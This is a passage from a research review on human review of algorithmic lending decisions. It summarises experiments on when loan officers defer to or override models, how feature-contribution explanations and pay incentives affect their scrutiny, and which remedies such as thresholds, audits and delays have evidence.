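| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | 37, including five professional fraud analysts | Fraud, credit, income and health cases | Eight kinds of contribution chart against no explanation | No reliable change | Not measured separately for wrong outputs; several charts raised confidence |
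| He and colleagues | 306 online participants | Loan approval | Dashboard or chatbots against the output alone | No significant change | Agreement rose from 74% to between 85% and 89%; errors caught fell from 30% to between 7% and 15% |
| Cau and Spano | 288 online participants | Loan approval | Four kinds of explanation, the output alone, or no model | No significant gain from SHAP charts | Counterfactuals may have helped people reject wrong outputs |
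| Belton and colleagues | 8,860 UK adults | Judging a decision on an imagined credit-card application | Features used, with or without a rule, against a table of all the data | Fell by 3 to 7 points | People accepted more decisions based on faulty reasoning; some groups missed slightly fewer data errors |

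## When do reviewers defer to the model, and what makes them question it?

Professional loan officers often override a model when they would do better to follow it. US loan specialists in one experiment made clearly less accurate decisions than the model would have, and loans handled by officers at a Chinese lender earned slightly less on average than the researchers estimate they would have on the model's terms. Making reviewers more sceptical therefore helps only if they question the right outputs. Their knowledge of the applicant, how the lender pays them and what the screen shows all seem to affect whether they do.

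### Loan officers who see only a recommendation

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, ran an experiment with 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 simplified versions of real applications with known outcomes, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. The specialists saw the application alone, with the model's estimated probability of repayment, or with a message that this estimate was above or below a threshold, and none of them saw feature contributions.

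| Shown beside the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Exact probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

A specialist who approved whenever the model's estimate was above 50%, and refused otherwise, would have been right 82% of the time. The model had all the information on the specialists' screens, and their own impressions added nothing to its predictions. So by overriding it, they made about 12 fewer correct decisions in every 100 when they saw the exact probability, and about eight fewer when they saw the 50% message. The online participants in He and colleagues' experiment deferred too much instead, accepting most of the model's errors.

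Compared with the exact probability, the 50% message raised accuracy by four percentage points (three after allowing for differences between applications) and saved about three seconds per decision. It probably helped because it covers every estimate from 50% to 100%. A specialist with a poor impression of an applicant might disregard an estimate of 51%, but "above 50%" sounds like firmer support. The message worked by making specialists defer more to the model, which was right only because they had no information that the model lacked. An officer with outside knowledge needs the exact number, because one reassuring fact might justify approving an applicant with a 45% chance of repayment but not one with a 5% chance.

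Other evidence favours the model when the human has no extra information. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting. But *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, an experiment on investment advice at a large European savings bank, found that bankers who reviewed AI advice did not override it inefficiently.

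### What the officer knows and the model doesn't

A Chinese company that lends to small businesses uses an AI system to recommend whether to approve each application, how much to lend, for how long and at what interest rate. The system draws on more than 20,000 variables. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 18,500 loans that the officers approved in 2024. The paper describes the system's recommendations but no feature contributions.

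The system had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. The company had brought officers back partly because the system was rejecting too many applicants, so it expected many overrides. The officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 13,377 yuan on the system's terms. Officers did better than the system on 52% of the loans, but a few large losses pulled their average down.

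Chen and colleagues then looked at when officers added or lost value. They measured the difference in profit between the officer's terms and the system's, as a percentage of the amount lent. The table converts their main results into percentage points:

| Circumstance | Change in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.86 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit involving the borrower | +0.60 |
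| Officer wrote long comments | +0.52 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.05 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 |
| Borrower also had loans from other institutions | −1.39 |
| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.68 |
| Officer approved the loan in the half hour before dinner | −0.37 |

The officers' comments included facts that a credit file might not show. One borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest, and another borrower was the plaintiff in a pending lawsuit. Such facts give an officer a reason to question a recommendation, and Chen and colleagues found that they helped most when the officer approved a loan that the system would have refused. Outside information also helped in medicine. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that information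 about the patient's circumstances improved radiologists' performance, while AI predictions did not improve it on average.

The lending results are correlations, and some have other explanations. Officers may have written more about borrowers who were already more promising. Borrowers with several loans may be riskier, and because officers usually lent more than the system recommended, a default would cost more. The comparison also can't show whether refusing a loan would have been better. When the system recommended refusal, it still suggested terms, and Chen and colleagues estimated what the loan would have earned on those terms. They have no data on applicants whom the officers refused.

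### When officers can see the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested explanations in a field experiment on loan evaluation. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview, Tian Lu of Arizona State University says that some evaluators could see the main signals behind the algorithm's recommendation and others could not. ASU News writes that officers were "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations, but when asked how, Lu describes this change to the display, not an instruction.

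According to Lu, showing evaluators the algorithm's signals didn't make them override it much more often, but it helped them choose better cases to override. They were more likely to do so when the signals seemed to contradict one another, and these overrides were more likely to improve the decision. Human review reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. Lu calls this a gain in fairness because wrongful rejection harms qualified applicants. The interview gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

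The misleading zero in applicant 1272's record is a contradiction of this kind, and an officer might notice it if a chart showed it as a reason for rejection. A missing reason is harder to notice, as in the FCA's experiment, where the list of features drew attention away from an income that the algorithm did not use. This difference may partly explain why explanations helped in one study and did harm in the other, though the evaluators' experience could also have mattered.

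A second field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company, suggests that officers need enough information about the borrower to check the model's reasons. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both extensive information about the borrower and machine-generated explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. An overlay that replaces the case file with four bars could remove the information that makes those bars useful. Lu and Zhang worked on both studies, so a trial by a different team would be valuable.

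Neither study supports telling officers to disagree with the model more in general. Lu says too much disagreement made decisions worse. When all mistakes are equally bad, extra overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct.

### How pay affects what reviewers want to know

Until July 2024, the Chinese lender did not explicitly count loan quality when it evaluated officers. It then began giving equal weight to the number of loans approved and the default rate on the previous 12 months' loans. Chen and colleagues found that after the change, officers' comments about borrowers were associated with larger gains in profit, and sharing a place of origin with the borrower no longer had a significant effect. But complicated applications did more damage than before, and the effects of fatigue became significant. Making officers answer for defaults may have made them more careful,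 but it also seems to have made the job more demanding.

Pay can also discourage reviewers from looking at an explanation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked online participants to act as loan officers for a private US lender. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, puts the number of participants at 2,512. They considered pairs of unemployed borrowers who had each asked for $10,000. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both. The loans were real, and participants knew that their answers might determine whether the lender approved them.

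*Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study, reports that some participants earned a fixed 50-cent bonus, while others earned $1 if the loan was repaid. Many could also choose whether to see an explanation. The trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), lists three versions: a vague description of the neural network, the same description with SHAP results for financial features, and one with SHAP results that also covered race and gender.

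In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. When the researcher, Chan, replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, the difference in avoidance almost disappeared. Some participants apparently avoided explanations because they preferred not to learn that a profitable recommendation might be discriminatory, rather than because they disliked extra information in general.

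Some reviewers changed their decision when the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk. The share who moved towards approving both loans rose by 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%, so roughly three-quarters still didn't override the AI.

This isn't evidence that explanations help people catch wrong predictions, because participants could have objected to how the AI reached its conclusion even if it was right that the second borrower was likely to default. The explanations were also unusually direct. A lender's model normally doesn't receive the applicant's race, so its chart would have no bar for race. The participants were members of the public with at most a dollar at stake, and a loan officer with a career to protect might behave differently.

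### Combining an explanation with private information

In Chan's second experiment, participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid, and fairness played no part. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that would show whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate.

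The new fact should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose that half of all high-risk labels come from employment gaps and half from large debts, and that 80% of borrowers in each group default. Someone who knows nothing else should predict default in either case, so the explanation is worthless. Now suppose that the risk is really only 10% when the label comes from a gap that the borrower spent studying:

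| What the reviewer knows about a borrower who was studying | Best prediction | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reason for the gap | Repayment (45% risk of default) | 55% |
| Also that the gap caused the label | Repayment (10% risk) | 90% |
| Also that debts caused the label | Default (80% risk) | 80% |

The explanation would raise the reviewer's average accuracy from 55% to 85%. Yet participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation after learning about the certificate. Their offers rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning, and the increase was 23.7%. They seem to have treated their private knowledge of the certificate as a substitute for the explanation, when they needed both.

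This is perhaps the best argument for showing contributions to an experienced analyst. An investigator who learns that a driver reported an accident late because of a hospital stay needs to know whether the late report caused the high fraud score. The bar for the late report gives an initial indication, though rerunning the model would be more direct. The experiment also suggests that training should include such examples, worked through in full, since analysts may not see the connection on their own. However, the experiment measured what people would pay, and a higher offer doesn't guarantee a better decision.

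### Why accepting is easier than checking

Checking takes up the reviewer's time, but the benefit often goes mostly to the employer. Suppose that phoning the garage about the motor claim costs the insurer $15 in investigator time, and a wrong decision costs it $4,800. The call is worthwhile for the insurer if it has more than about a 0.3% chance of preventing the mistake. But an investigator who is judged on the number of files closed loses time on the call and gains little from preventing the mistake.

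Reviewers can become more likely to defer as a model becomes more accurate. A reviewer who checks everything finds an error about every four files if the model is wrong in 28 cases out of 100, but only about every 50 files if it is wrong in two. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) uses a formal model to show that people have less reason to stay attentive as AI improves, so a more accurate system may lead to worse decisions once a person is involved. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) studies reviewers for whom starting a check takes effort. In that theory, the best advice is designed around the point where a reviewer decides to start checking, even if that loses fine distinctions between scores.

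A plausible reason may also persuade people to stop checking. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants preferred explanations that fitted what they already believed. For loans, many pointed confidently to employment or income. That study asked about preferences, but a recent experiment examined the decisions of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that AI recommendations with reasons may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes the problem as a loss of "productive overrides", cases where a person corrects an AI error. The evaluators read narrative explanations, which may be more persuasive than a chart and harder to check against a case file.

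Time pressure makes reviewers perform worse, but not necessarily defer more. At the Chinese lender, the drop in performance before dinner was significant only for loans that the system had recommended refusing. The tired officers in that group were overriding the system and choosing worse terms, rather than accepting its output too readily.

Accountability can push people towards acceptance if a mistaken override brings more blame than a mistake shared with the model. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is wrong, and suppose that a mistaken override costs the officer $k$ times as much as wrongly accepting an output. The officer gains from overriding only if

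$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a mistaken override and a mistaken acceptance bring equal blame, $k$ is 1 and the officer should override whenever the model is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings twice the blame, the officer has to be 67% sure the model is wrong before overriding, so one who is 60% sure will accept an output that is probably wrong. US mortgage lenders have another reason to follow recommendations. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that an automated underwriting system's recommendation affects how easily a lender can sell a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage buyers.

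A lender could reduce this imbalance by reviewing a sample of acceptances as closely as it reviews overrides. It could also record whether officers opened the explanation. Altiorem reports that when Chan let other participants penalize people who had accepted biased recommendations, the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn about the bias.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

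Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the score is a popular proposal, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the apartment experiments, the formula made people significantly worse at correcting the model, but not when they gave their own estimate first. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, everyone decided first, yet those who then used the dashboard caught only 15% of the model's errors. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked their specialists for an early estimate in a random 90% of cases and found no systematic effect on final decisions. The extra step takes time on every file, so a lender should test it before requiring it. It does leave a record of what the officer thought before seeing the model's output.

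Showing uncertainty helps less than one might expect. Giving reviewers an exact probability produced a two-point gain over the application alone, which was not statistically significant. The simpler message worked only at the 50% threshold, which matched the equal penalties for the two kinds of mistake. A lender that loses more from a default than from a lost customer would need a higher threshold for repayment. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that setting a threshold for each specialist, based on their past decisions, would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) describes a planned test of this approach with 200 to 300 loan specialists, and the trial was still running when its registration was last updated.

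Another option is to recommend a decision only when the case is clear. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe a model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which people face an extra penalty for mistakes that go against a recommendation. In uncertain cases, showing only the score can be better, because the officer then has no recommendation to go against.

An overlay could also delay the explanation or show it only on request. *The Power of Disagreement* cites a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues whose title states that "cognitive forcing functions can reduce overreliance on AI". These functions are design features that make people think before accepting an answer. But when reviewers in Chan's study could choose whether to open the explanation, fewer than half did, and those with money at stake were the least willing. A short compulsory delay would avoid this problem, although none of the lending trials in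 this section tested one.

None of them tested links from each contribution to its source record either. The case for links is still fairly strong, because an officer who could open the payment history behind "months since last late payment: 0" would see that there were no late payments. Lu and Zhang's finding that explanations worked best alongside plenty of information also supports them. But links could slow reviews considerably. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists took about 43 seconds per application with the 50% message, so checking four records at 20 seconds each would almost triple the time. An overlay could limit the delay by highlighting only the entries that conflict with others in the file.

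A lender could also test its officers on past loans, as suggested earlier for supervisors, by mixing the files into their normal queue. A reliable result requires many files. If an officer catches six of 20 of the model's errors in these files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. If the officer catches 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 21% to 39%. If the model is wrong about 28% of files, a representative sample with 100 errors contains roughly 360 files. Reviewing them would take about four hours at 43 seconds each, or 180 hours at half an hour each.

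A lender could save time by planting more errors than officers normally see, but officers might notice and start overriding correct outputs too. Keeping the usual error rate and pooling results across a whole team would probably work better. The lender could also use the same files to test the feature-contribution overlay by showing it to half the team and only the score to the other half.
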